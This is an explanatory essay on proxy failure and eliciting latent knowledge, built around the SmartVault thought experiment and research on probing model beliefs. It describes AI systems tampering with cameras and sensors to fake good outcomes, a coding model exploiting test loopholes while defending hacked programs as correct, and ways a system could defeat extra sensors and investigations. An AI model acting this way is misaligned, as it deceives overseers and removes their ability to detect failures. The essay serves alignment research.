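# Proxy failures that an AI model knows about but no human evaluator can detect

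## Proxy failure and the evaluator who could expose it

An AI system usually works towards a goal through a proxy, a measure that stands in for the outcome people want because that outcome is hard to measure or write down. Proxy failure occurs when the system does well on the measure but badly on the outcome. People can often catch it by examining the result more closely. Sometimes they can't, because everything a human could observe matches what a good outcome would have produced, even though the system that brought the result about carries information about what really happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave its name to the resulting problem of how to train a model to report facts that its own predictions depend on but that no camera or sensor shows.

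The principle behind proxy failure is Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Marilyn Strathern later generalized this to say that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Schools that teach to the test are the stock example. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its publication count. At first the department gets more research done, but later it floods the journals with variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for this rise and fall in small simulated worlds where an agent acts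 to collect numerical rewards. As they increased the pressure to optimize a proxy reward, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

A model with two goods, which Neth takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, shows where the drop comes from. Value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and limited resources allow only combinations with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimizer (the system or search process that picks actions scoring well on the proxy) maximizes x alone. It puts every resource into happiness, so beauty falls to zero and x ends at about 4.25. Whether this outcome is a harm or an improvement depends on where the world started. A world that started at x = y = 3, with a total of 6, loses about 1.75, while one that started at x = y = 2, with a total of 4, gains about 0.25.

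### Failure without a true objective

The two-goods model and the simulations both begin with an explicit true objective. Neth stipulates the sum x + y, and Karwowski and colleagues draw the true reward at random. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent would do better with an uninformed policy than by maximizing a proxy, unless an astronomical amount of information went into the proxy. Stating that theorem also requires a true reward function. Outside such models, people cannot write down the true objective. This makes failure hard to establish, because a high proxy score is not enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations go wrong, points out that one also needs an independent measure of the target.

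Neth's argument needs only an ordering of possible states of the world, not exact utilities. The ordering can be incomplete, as long as there is some unmeasured good for which the present state ranks above every state where that good is at its minimum. But someone still has to supply the ordering, and Steiner, in the five-post sequence *Reducing Goodhart*, denies that there is a single correct one.

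The argument starts from the fact that humans are physical systems. The brain contains no list of values to read off, so inferring a person's values requires first choosing a model of the person. The model must specify which behaviour expresses a preference and which is a slip or an addiction, and how to interpret someone who says one thing in the morning and another at night. Several models can fit the facts about equally well but imply that the person wants different things. In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner insists that more evidence would not remove this uncertainty, as it would ordinary uncertainty. Even complete knowledge of the state of a person's brain could leave more than one acceptable reading of what they want.

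In familiar cases, having more than one model of what people want makes no difference. Dolphins rewarded for each piece of rubbish they bring out of their pool learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. Any sensible model of the trainers implies that they want a clean pool, so everyone agrees that the scheme failed. The models give different answers in situations far from ordinary life, and hard optimization tends to push the world towards such situations. Steiner thinks that the notion of a human preference starts to break down there, and does not think that there is a hidden correct answer to find. The proposal is therefore to compare sets of inferred values with one another instead of comparing proxies with true values.

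A defender of true values can reply that it was always generous to assume a perfect standard. If proxies fail even in a model that has one, removing it can only make things worse, so the warning in Goodhart's law still holds. That seems right, but the warning isn't enough to identify a particular outcome as a proxy failure. That requires a standard to compare the proxy with, and it should be one that could exist.

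Other evaluators could exist. An evaluator is a person, a procedure or a model that judges how good an outcome is from the information it has. One evaluator is stronger than another when it has more information or reasons better, so that the weaker one would accept its judgement as a correction. A proxy failure, on this definition, occurs when an optimizer works on a weaker evaluator's judgement and reaches an outcome on which a stronger evaluator would overrule it. Think of a buyer who walks through a freshly painted house and loves it. A surveyor finds the damp that the seller painted over, and the buyer reads the survey and withdraws the offer. Nobody had to know the buyer's true values to see that the paint had beaten the viewing. (It matters that the surveyor brought information. A smooth salesman could have changed the buyer's mind as well, and that would have corrected nothing.)

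Steiner compares models of a person and this definition compares judges of an outcome, but both check one imperfect standard against another. Some definitions in machine learning already come close to this. *MONA* (2025) describes reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the system's designer "would not want if they understood". A designer who understands is a stronger evaluator than the designer who wrote the reward.

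Even the strongest possible human evaluator, with every instrument and unlimited patience, might approve an outcome in which something has gone badly wrong. No human can overrule her, so the definition finds no failure. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, a viewer concludes that paperclips are worth a life's work, and he can find no step in his deliberation that looks wrong. They suggest asking what he would have concluded had he watched any of the other advertisements he might just as well have seen. Almost all of those possible versions of him think the paperclip future is bad and can raise the objection he no longer raises. This remedy amounts to finding more evaluators, and they offer it only as a best guess.

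In the paperclip story, the viewer's judgement fails, though he may have all the facts. An evaluator at the top of the ordering can also fail with sound judgement, because a fact is missing from every observation a human could make. If that fact exists somewhere else, giving it to her and letting her judge again extends the ordering upwards.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues built their report around a scenario of this kind. The SmartVault is a building with sensors and actuators that protect a diamond from theft. Its owner can see the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them for her. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. Humans rate the forecast videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings.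 A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast video gets a good rating from the second model. This rating is a proxy for what the owner wants, which is for the diamond to stay in the vault.

Some action sequences are simple enough for her to follow from beginning to end. Many are much too complicated, and she can judge those only by the video. The search may have found a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that interferes with the camera. Interfering with the camera is measurement tampering, which means making the measurements show a good outcome without producing that outcome.

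Three plans are enough to show how the search goes wrong. The scores in the table are invented for illustration and run from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent).

| Plan | Score from a human who sees only the camera | Score from the same human, told what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Let a visible break-in happen | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Place a picture of the diamond before the camera | 0.98 | 0.02 |

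The picture can score higher on camera than real guarding because a real room has shadows and an occasional scuffle at the door, while the picture shows only a diamond. A search on the camera score therefore selects the picture, which scores 0.08 higher than guarding on camera but 0.88 lower on the right-hand score. A search on the right-hand score selects guarding.

The two scores are the same for guarding and for the break-in, so a designer who had tested the system only on those plans would have had no reason to distrust the camera. A search too weak to find the picture plan would also have chosen well. The proxy fails only when the search is strong enough to find a plan on which the two scores differ, and that plan will be chosen even if its camera score is only slightly higher than the others.

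The human behind the right-hand column is an informed human evaluator, someone who judges an outcome after receiving honest answers from the model about what happened. In the version that Christiano and colleagues give, she asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, hears that it is not, and changes her rating. She need not understand how the tampering worked. Her values and her powers of reasoning are the same in both columns, and the only difference is one more fact. That keeps the example clear of Steiner's difficulty, since any reasonable reading of the owner has her preferring a diamond to a photograph of one. (Border cases of what counts as the diamond, such as a stone whose atoms someone replaces one at a time, are a separate problem.)

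The result does not depend on these particular numbers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, when those people observe only part of what happens. It models the human as someone who holds beliefs about the unseen part and usually prefers what looks better given those beliefs. Under conditions the paper specifies, the training must produce a system that inflates its apparent performance, goes to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or does both.

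### Who has the missing fact

How people can address such a failure depends on where they could find the fact that would change their verdict. Often a better human check would supply it. The dolphins' trainers can inspect the entire pool before they give the reward. Steiner also recalls an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball, and the robot fooled them by moving its hand between the camera and the ball. A view from the side would have shown that it wasn't holding the ball. Such checks take effort, and Steiner expects them to work while the overseers understand what the AI system is doing and to fail dramatically otherwise.

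At the other extreme, nobody knows about the failure. Suppose the winning plan floods the vault with a gas that keeps thieves away but will make the owner ill years later, through a mechanism that no human or model has worked out. The camera shows a diamond, and the diamond is really there. The predictor has no information about the illness, so even if it answered all the owner's questions honestly, she would remain as satisfied as before. She could learn of the danger only from new evidence about the world.

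The remaining case is the one for which Christiano and colleagues coined the phrase "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose that the picture is flawless, and that the actions which put it in place are so intricate that no inspection open to a human would reveal them. The predictor has nevertheless forecast the camera image correctly. It could hardly have done so, they argue, without representing the tampering in some form, because from that moment on the image no longer depends on what is in the room. (Exactly when such a representation amounts to knowledge takes more care to say.)

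The usual remedies for proxy failure do not work in this case. Neth considers a modest remedy, optimizing a proxy while things improve and stopping when they get worse, but grants that it assumes someone can tell which is happening. Here the owner cannot tell, because she would see her ratings rise and have no reason to stop. *MONA* notes that existing methods against reward hacking do not solve cases in which human overseers cannot detect the problem. However, the owner would be an evaluator who objects to the picture if she knew one more fact, which she could get from the predictor.

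## When a model can be said to know that its proxy has failed

Asking the predictor for the missing fact makes sense only if the predictor has it. Christiano and colleagues infer that it does because its forecasts are accurate. Once a picture covers the lens, a predictor that worked out the image from the state of the room would eventually predict the wrong image.

Suppose that the predictor condenses the footage and the planned actions into an internal state, then computes each forecast from that state and what happens in the vault afterwards. If guarding the diamond and putting up the picture led to the same internal state, the predictor would make the same forecast in both cases for any later event. But when the lights in the vault go out, a camera facing the room shows darkness, while a camera facing a backlit picture still shows a diamond. A predictor that gets both cases right must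 therefore have a different internal state in each.

Christiano and colleagues analyze this for a predictor that uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark which variables depend on which. The predictor fixes the variables for the past footage and the planned actions, computes the probabilities of the other variables' possible values, and uses the result to predict the future video. If it predicts a diamond on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to be represented somewhere among those other variables. They chose the Bayes net as a simple test case. They expect that a real predictor would be messier and might rely on heuristics and correlations.

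The argument establishes only a difference inside the predictor, and only where the images would differ. If a device in front of the lens imitated the room perfectly, including the lights going out, the predictor could forecast the images accurately without distinguishing the device from the room. Such a device is hard to imagine in practice, because it could break or lose power, and a predictor that did not account for it would then be wrong about the images.

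### Correct forecasts without knowledge

A predictor can also get the image right by a shortcut. Suppose its training data contained a few hundred episodes in which a certain sequence of actuator movements slid a picture in front of the lens, and the camera showed a diamond afterwards every time. The predictor could learn only that an image of a diamond follows this sequence. It would then forecast the outcome of the picture plan correctly without representing the picture.

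New circumstances would expose the shortcut, since it can't be used to predict what the camera will show when the lights fail or the picture slips. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent can solve a decision task robustly, coping with new circumstances, only if it has learned a causal model of the process that produces its data. A causal model represents which things influence which, so it can be used to work out what would follow if something changed. The result holds for any training method and architecture.

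The theorem applies only to robust agents. It does not cover an agent that does well only in circumstances like those of its training, such as the shortcut predictor. To apply it to the SmartVault's predictor, one would have to treat the choice of a forecast as the decision and show that the forecasts stay accurate when conditions change. The owner could gather evidence of this even for plans she cannot follow, because she needs only the forecast and the footage that came afterwards, but she would have to carry out the plans and might lose the diamond. Even if she showed that the forecasts stay accurate, she would not learn where in the predictor the causal model sits, because the theorem covers every architecture alike. She also could not conclude that some part of the model corresponds to what she calls the diamond.

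Some systems have no component that predicts what their actions will do. Suppose a builder tries ten thousand random action sequences on a real vault, shows people the footage and keeps the sequence they rate highest. The picture plan may well win even though nothing in the system forecast its effects. Steiner's robot, which moved its hand between the camera and the ball, could have learned its trick this way. Natural selection produces bark-coloured moths by a similar process, without any moth knowing how birds see. Questioning the system after such a search would not reveal what the plan does, because no part of the system ever represented it.

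An accidental exploit of this kind is less likely when a search works through a predictor, as it does in the SmartVault. The predictor might wrongly predict that a sequence of actions will strengthen the locks when it will knock the camera sideways. But a mistake like that would rarely leave a convincing image of a diamond on the screen, because the details that make a fake image convincing have little to do with the details that strengthen a lock. A plan that fools the camera flawlessly at the first attempt is therefore some evidence that the predictor correctly modeled how the plan would work. This evidence is weaker if the system had many earlier attempts to learn from.

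The fact can also be in one part of a system and missing from another. Designers often train a policy, a model that maps observations directly to actions, so that the system doesn't have to search through plans each time. Christiano and colleagues mention that a more realistic SmartVault might have one, and that they would want to recover what every such learned model knows. The policy might have learned to put up the picture because plans of that kind got good ratings, while only the predictor represents what the picture does to the camera. If the owner asked the policy whether the camera showed the room, the honest answer would be that it could not tell. If the designers then deployed the policy without the predictor, no part of the system would represent the fact.

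Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that works out which objects a room contains and then trains a small special-purpose model to simulate them faster. This inner model may contain facts that appear nowhere else in the predictor. They think a realistic system would probably have many such inner models, with no clean boundaries between them. So whether "the AI" knows about the picture may depend on which part of it one means.

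### Cases that leave no room for doubt

Christiano and colleagues want to test proposals for training models to answer honestly. A proposal fails if there is a case in which the trained model gives a bad answer despite knowing better. They do not try to define knowledge, because the test only requires cases in which nobody would dispute that the model knows better. They set three conditions for such cases.

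One condition is that the model understands the question. They suggest it is enough for the model to predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question asked to clarify its terms. For example, a model that can predict what people would say about diamonds, fakes and empty rooms has what it needs to understand "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The answer must also be plainly wrong. This usually requires a narrow question, meaning one about a concrete fact whose answer is not borderline. The owner may be unable to follow how a robber got the diamond out, but she can easily understand that it is gone.

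Finally, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while reporting that the event does not happen. For example, the predictor might forecast that the camera will show a diamond because the plan replaces the real one with a convincing fake, while the system reports to the owner that the real diamond is still there.

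In an appendix, they explain this last condition. The fact must affect which forecasts are right. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track the fact and thereby improve the model's forecasts. The feature must also help in the particular case being considered. The model's output must do much better in the real world than it would in a world where the wrong answer was true.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a backlit picture stands in front of the camera lens and the lights in the vault go out at midnight. A predictor that represents the picture gives a 0.95 probability that the camera image will stay bright. A standard penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what the camera then shows. The image stays bright, so the penalty is about 0.05. If the camera faced the room, the image would go dark and the penalty for the same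 forecast would be about 3.0. A shortcut predictor that was never trained on this situation might give 0.5 to each image, and its penalty would be about 0.69 in both cases. Only the first predictor's forecast depends on the picture being there.

Christiano and colleagues treat these criteria as strong evidence when they all hold together, but not as necessary conditions. They do not know how to test for them in an arbitrary model, and for now they rely on human judgement to decide. They think research can proceed without a better definition of its goal, because the methods they consider fail even in cases where nobody doubts that the model knew. A method that failed only in debatable cases would already be an advance.

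That is a good answer for someone who wants to show that a method fails. It is less helpful to an owner who wants to know whether a particular model has told her everything relevant, because when the model doesn't mention a fact, she cannot tell whether it withheld the fact or never had it.

### From an anomaly to a motive

The claim that a model knows its proxy has failed can mean several things, some of which can be true of a system without the others. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes the concepts active in a system from the propositions it represents, and both from its attitudes to those propositions. If the concepts of killing and of humans are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents the proposition that some group of people is unsuccessful, it might believe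 this, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Similarly, activity related to cameras and pictures could mean that the predictor takes the camera to be covered, that it is considering what would happen if it were, or that it represents covering the camera as the next step of the plan.

The table sets out four claims that people might have in mind, with what each would amount to in the SmartVault.

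| Claim about the model | In the SmartVault | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It registers an anomaly | The footage is unlike what the predictor expected | Its forecasts become less certain or less accurate |
| It represents the fact | Some internal state tracks whether a picture covers the lens | Altering that state alters the forecasts to match |
| It represents the gap | The model predicts a good rating and also predicts that the owner would object if told | It predicts both judgements correctly when they differ |
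| It acts because of the gap | The model chooses the picture because the owner will not find out | Removing its representation of the gap changes its choice |

The predictor may assign a low probability to some footage because a picture covers the lens, the lens is dirty or a cat is in the vault. The low probability alone does not show which of these is the cause.

A predictor may represent the fact without having any information about people. It could contain an excellent model of lenses and light, represent exactly what the picture does to the image, and have no variable for what anyone would think of it. This is enough for the owner, because she can supply the objection herself once she has the fact. Recovering latent knowledge (information that a model represents and uses but that its outputs do not reveal) therefore does not require the model to represent that its proxy has failed.

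Representing the gap also requires the model to predict what the owner will see and what she would say if she knew. In Christiano and colleagues' description of the SmartVault, the model that imitates human ratings can predict that the owner will like the video, and the predictor can represent that the video is misleading. Together they have much of the information needed to describe the failure, but the design doesn't require any component to combine it.

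The SmartVault's search does not choose its actions because of the gap between the camera score and what the owner wants. It puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera because that gets the highest camera score, and it would do so even if the owner would be delighted to find out. A system that acted because of the gap might guard the diamond on days when the owner was due to visit and put up the picture on other days. The camera could show the same thing in both cases, but most people would call only the second system deceptive.

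### What makes an internal state a belief

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that language models believe anything, and if they are right, a model may not know anything either. Chalmers avoids the dispute by using a category broader than belief, which includes the states of a thermostat. A thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70, and one can say so without claiming that it has a mind. On this approach, the owner can ask whether the predictor represents the camera as covered without settling whether the predictor has a mind.

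Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs that are currently active from dormant ones, which a system has only in the sense that something could activate them. In a neural network, the active beliefs would be in the activations (the numbers the network computes for a particular input) and the dormant ones in the weights (the numbers fixed by training). The predictor's weights might encode the fact that a picture can fool a camera. But the owner needs to know whether a picture will fool the camera under this plan. If the predictor represents that anywhere, it does so in its activations while it processes the plan.

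Many theories explain an internal state's content by the information it carries, by how the system uses it, or by both. In the first kind of explanation, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. In the second, its content depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. Chalmers reports a widely held view that neither is enough alone. Correlation works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several possible contents open.

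An experiment with the board game Othello shows how the two can be combined. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game, then trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's activity as input, to identify which pieces were on which squares. The probes succeeded, which showed that the activity contained this information but not that the network used it. The researchers therefore altered the activity that corresponded to a black piece on a square so that it corresponded to a white one, and the network's moves changed to suit a white piece. The equivalent test in the SmartVault would be to find the state that tracks the picture, reverse it, and see whether the predictor now forecasts darkness when the lights go out.

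Such tests can also give mixed results. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the edit had changed something like a belief. But when a prompt said that Rome has a tower and left the name blank, the model did not fill in the Eiffel Tower, so whether it "believed" the tower was in Rome depended on whether the prompt started with the tower or the city.

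Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose requirements that a representation inside a language model must meet to count as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe do not carry over. An economist can ask someone for the probability x of an event and promise to pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. If the person thinks that the probability is p, the expected payment is highest at x = p, so the person has a reason to answer honestly. A language model cannot receive the money, and nothing suggests that it would care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter every number in the model, which they cannot do with a brain.

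The objection that language models only predict the next word does not show that they know nothing, because what training rewards does not determine how a model achieves it. Evolution rewarded humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Whether a language model does the same is an open question that has to be investigated.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

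- Accuracy: the beliefs that researchers decode are mostly true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: they fit together logically and stay the same when someone rephrases the sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding them works across subjects, for the locations of cities as well as the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the representation when it produces its output.

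A probe's accuracy on one set of sentences doesn't establish that it detects whether a model takes a sentence to be true. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that other researchers had trained for this purpose. The probes had been right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had some training on other negations. The probes had detected something that merely happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties could do the same, such as being both true and easy to verify online.

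In the SmartVault example, the rival property is what someone watching the camera would believe. It matches the truth in every case the owner can judge correctly from the footage, and she would have to draw her test questions from those cases. She can test for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows how many stars the Milky Way contains, but a coherent believer will hold that the number is either even or odd. But someone fooled by the camera can also have perfectly coherent beliefs. Uniformity doesn't distinguish the truth from what the viewer would believe either, because one can ask, about any subject, what the camera would lead someone to believe.

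Checking which representations the predictor uses looks more promising. What the camera shows next depends on whether a picture covers the lens, and usually not on what the owner thinks, so an accurate predictor should use a representation of the picture and have little need for one of the owner's beliefs. The difference is smaller when her beliefs affect events. If she becomes suspicious and walks into the vault, she may take the picture down, and a predictor that forecasts this will also use a representation of her beliefs.

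### Evidence from language models

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about these distinctions. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether a model notices that someone is altering its output as it writes. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 openly available models, pairing each of 100 simple factual questions with each of 101 replacements.

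One measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token (a word or a piece of one). Cetoli averaged it over the eight tokens after each replacement and compared the result with the average for an untouched answer to the same question. Surprisal was higher after a replacement in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54, which means that the typical probability the models gave to a token was between 6% and 42% lower.

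Three of the 19 models then judged all the replies by majority vote. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been switched, and no model said so in more than 1.3% of its replies. The models remarked far more often that a word was out of place, with rates ranging from 1% of replies for some models to 46% for others. When they explained the odd word, they usually gave an innocent but false cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. One reply apologized for having written "Rowboat".

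Cetoli concludes that every model registers the interference internally and that almost none can report what happened. The surprisal supports only the weakest claim in the table, because a sentence with "scarf" in the middle is harder to continue even for a model with no representation of tampering. The models also had little evidence of the real cause. They received the altered text but no sign of the program that altered it, so a typo was a reasonable guess. The SmartVault's predictor has more evidence of the cause, because its input includes the actions that put up the picture.

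Models with larger rises in surprisal were no more likely to comment. The model with the largest rise flagged an odd word in 13% of its replies, while the one that flagged most often, at 46%, had a rise of only 0.18. The models were fairly small, some ran in compressed form, and Cetoli did not adapt the prompts to activate their reasoning modes, so the most capable systems might do better.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), a study of models that game their tests, comes closer to showing that a model knows about the gap. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems. Its reward, the proxy, was the share of tests that its program passed in an incomplete suite. The suite had three loopholes. One let a program pass a sorting test without sorting anything, by returning an object that compares as equal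 to everything. The researchers also used a complete suite to measure whether the program worked, and counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the complete suite.

The pass rate on the proxy climbed to 0.86. On the complete suite it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 of training and then fell to 0.12. Hacking became frequent at about step 164.

At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs without their test results. They asked questions to check whether it could tell if a program solved the task, predict whether the program would pass the proxy tests, and identify a loophole that explained the difference. Two other language models scored the answers. The three abilities passed the researchers' threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103, all before hacking became frequent. However, the threshold was low. At step 40,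 the model still defended 82% of hacked programs as correct in its reasoning and admitted failure in 11%. By step 200, it defended 14% and admitted failure in 74%.

The scores also helped predict later hacking. Among versions of the model that hacked in fewer than 5% of cases, those with high scores on all three abilities together hacked in 37% of cases twenty steps later. This suggests that the model was acquiring a representation of the gap before regularly exploiting it.

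It is harder to establish whether the model exploited the gap because it represented the gap. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and changed their rewards. When they closed two of the loopholes, the copy moved to the remaining one, which its answers identified 12 to 17 steps before its hacking caught up. When they rewarded another copy according to the complete suite, its hack rate dropped from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps, but the combined score for the three abilities hardly changed. So a model can represent a gap without acting on it. After 80 steps they restored the old reward, and frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The surviving knowledge may explain the speed, though the training could also have left a habit of writing such programs that revived quickly.

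In a more direct test, the researchers removed the directions in the model's activations that corresponded to the three abilities, and the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. Accuracy on coding tasks without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, so the intervention had not simply made the model a worse programmer. This is the best evidence in the study that the model acted because of what it represented. But the intervention also reduced the number of programs that passed the proxy and partly met the complete tests, and it increased the number of ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues therefore conclude that the directions matter for behaviour that takes the evaluator into account, including but not limited to cheating.

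In one case late in training, the study's model wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer, that its object faked equality without sorting the list, that the tests would accept it anyway, and that it would submit it. When a model writes this and then submits the program, there is little reason to doubt that it represented the gap. A chain of thought that mentions no loophole is much weaker evidence of ignorance, since nearly a third (32.7%) of the loophole recognition that direct questions brought out was missing from the chain of thought.

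That figure may include loopholes that the model found only when asked about them and had not represented while writing the program. The activations do not rule this out, because the researchers recorded them while the model was processing the same questions. When the model defended a hacked program as correct in its chain of thought, as it often did early on, it is hard to tell whether it was sincerely mistaken or making an excuse. Cetoli's results are a reason for caution, because the models in that experiment gave false accounts of their own output although nothing rewarded them for doing so.

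In both studies the researchers could check the facts. Cetoli knew which words had changed because the program changed them. Beigi and colleagues could identify the hacks because they had the complete test suite, which was a stronger evaluator than the proxy and existed before the experiment began. Any confirmed case must involve some check of this kind, because no one can confirm that a model knew of a failure without independently establishing that the failure occurred. The owner of the SmartVault could put the same questions to her system and record the same activations, but if the picture is flawless, she has nothing to score the answers against.

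## Whether better checks could let a human detect the failure

If the owner could find the picture herself, she could use that to score the answers. She might put a second camera in the vault, pay an expert to go through the plan, or get another AI system to help her look. Whether any of these would work depends on what "undetectable" means, which could be at least three different things.

The failure may be hidden only from the present evaluator. For example, the owner may be fooled by a picture placed in front of the only camera, when a cheap second camera on the side wall would have shown the back of the picture. A failure is beyond affordable checking if no human could find it with the tools, time and AI help anyone could reasonably pay for. For example, learning how the plan corrupts the camera's memory might take twenty years of research. A failure is beyond any human check if every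 instrument and experiment available to people would give the same result as if the diamond were really there. An argument that holds for one of these situations may not hold for the others.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, and even cameras that watch one another, but they do not want to rely on this because it may stop working once the system's plans become sophisticated enough. A person who visits the vault and writes a report is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. They also think it is dangerous if the owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

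### More sensors and more experiments

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) examines several kinds of more thorough checks. It responds to ideas from researchers including David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell, who won prizes for them from the center (*Prizes for ELK proposals*).

The owner could install a second set of sensors that the predictor never has to forecast, and show their readings to the people who answer questions about the vault. A search that maximizes the first camera's score gains nothing by also fooling a microphone, so the microphone may expose a crude trick. Sensors of a different type are the most useful, because a picture that covers one camera might also cover a second camera beside it.

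The Center's objection applies once those people's answers are used to train a model. The model could learn to predict all the readings, including the held-out ones, and give whatever answer a human would draw from the full set. It might notice the extra sensors or infer them from the owner's past behaviour, and when unsure it could assume a sensor was there. Its answers would then be only as good as the larger set of sensors. The owner can still learn the truth from the microphone readings, but the model would not report a plan that fools every sensor she can afford.

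Held-out sensors also become less reliable as tests the more they are used to revise designs. If the microphone exposes one design and the engineers revise it until the alarms stop, they have selected for designs that pass the microphone check, and the microphone has become part of the proxy.

Instead of installing every useful sensor, the owner could have a model predict what other sensors would have shown. She would place real sensors at random, train the model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then request predictions for many sensors that she never built. But every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. If the model's evidence shows that the vault has no X-ray scanner, the model may treat a description of one as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, and predict a reading on that basis. The model would do no better by ignoring that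 evidence and assuming that the scanner existed, since its predictions might then be very strange.

Even a perfect forecast of the scanner's reading might not help. If the system looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds, it would have tampered with the scanner too, so the correct forecast is the tampered reading. The Center also describes a case beyond any human check, in which many tiny machines take apart the objects in the room and replace them with imitations. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the cracking sound and produce a yolk in time.

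The owner could also investigate after the plan has run. For example, another AI system might explain how to build an X-ray machine that would show that the pedestal is empty. This fails if the tampering also affects the instruments that record the experiment and no sequence of actions can repair them, or if the equipment no longer responds to her commands. She might use the same sensors and actuators as the system, reasoning that it could not spoil them without handicapping itself. But the system may have built other tools by then, or it may have altered the video so that it looks harmless to people but still carries the information the system needs.

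An experiment can also create the evidence it is supposed to find. If an AI system can propose actions that make any vault look suspicious, a suspicious result isn't evidence of tampering. The check could still work if exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than faking it. The owner could then look for the shortest sequence of actions that makes the vault look suspicious, and treat a short sequence as a warning of possible tampering.

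The Alignment Research Center uses a small calculation to show how this might backfire. Suppose that when an AI system spends 10N + 100 steps tampering, undoing the tampering and revealing the problem takes N steps.

| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 200 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 |
| 3,100 | 300 |

The Center treats 200 steps of tampering as a simple attempt, which takes only 10 steps to undo. It claims that after 1,100 steps of tampering, the 100 steps needed to undo it are more than tampering from scratch would take. The formula does not support this. Tampering takes 100 steps even when N is zero, so 100 steps of undoing only equal the shortest possible tampering and are half as long as the simple attempt. Undoing takes longer than the shortest tampering once the system has spent more than 1,100 steps, and longer than the simple attempt once it has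 spent more than 2,100.

The conclusion that the most heavily tampered vault can look the safest also needs another assumption. If 200 steps were enough to fake a suspicious reading in any vault, they would be enough in the tampered one, which would then look no safer than a normal vault. The tampering must therefore block fakes as well, perhaps because the sensors now show a tidy room whatever anyone does. With that assumption and slightly larger numbers, the argument works. An owner who raised the alarm at anything under 200 steps would catch every tampering attempt shorter than 2,100 steps but miss the more thorough ones, and a search that kept only plans that passed her test could end up selecting the ones she missed. People could still expose this tampering with enough steps, so the example concerns how much checking they can do in practice.

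The last of these proposals is to look for covert tampering by checking whether a plan is similar to one that tampers in a way anyone could see. A plan that puts a false image on the camera presumably has to specify that image somewhere. If a small change to the plan would make the camera show a diamond floating in mid-air, the owner could tell that the original plan controls the image, even without understanding how.

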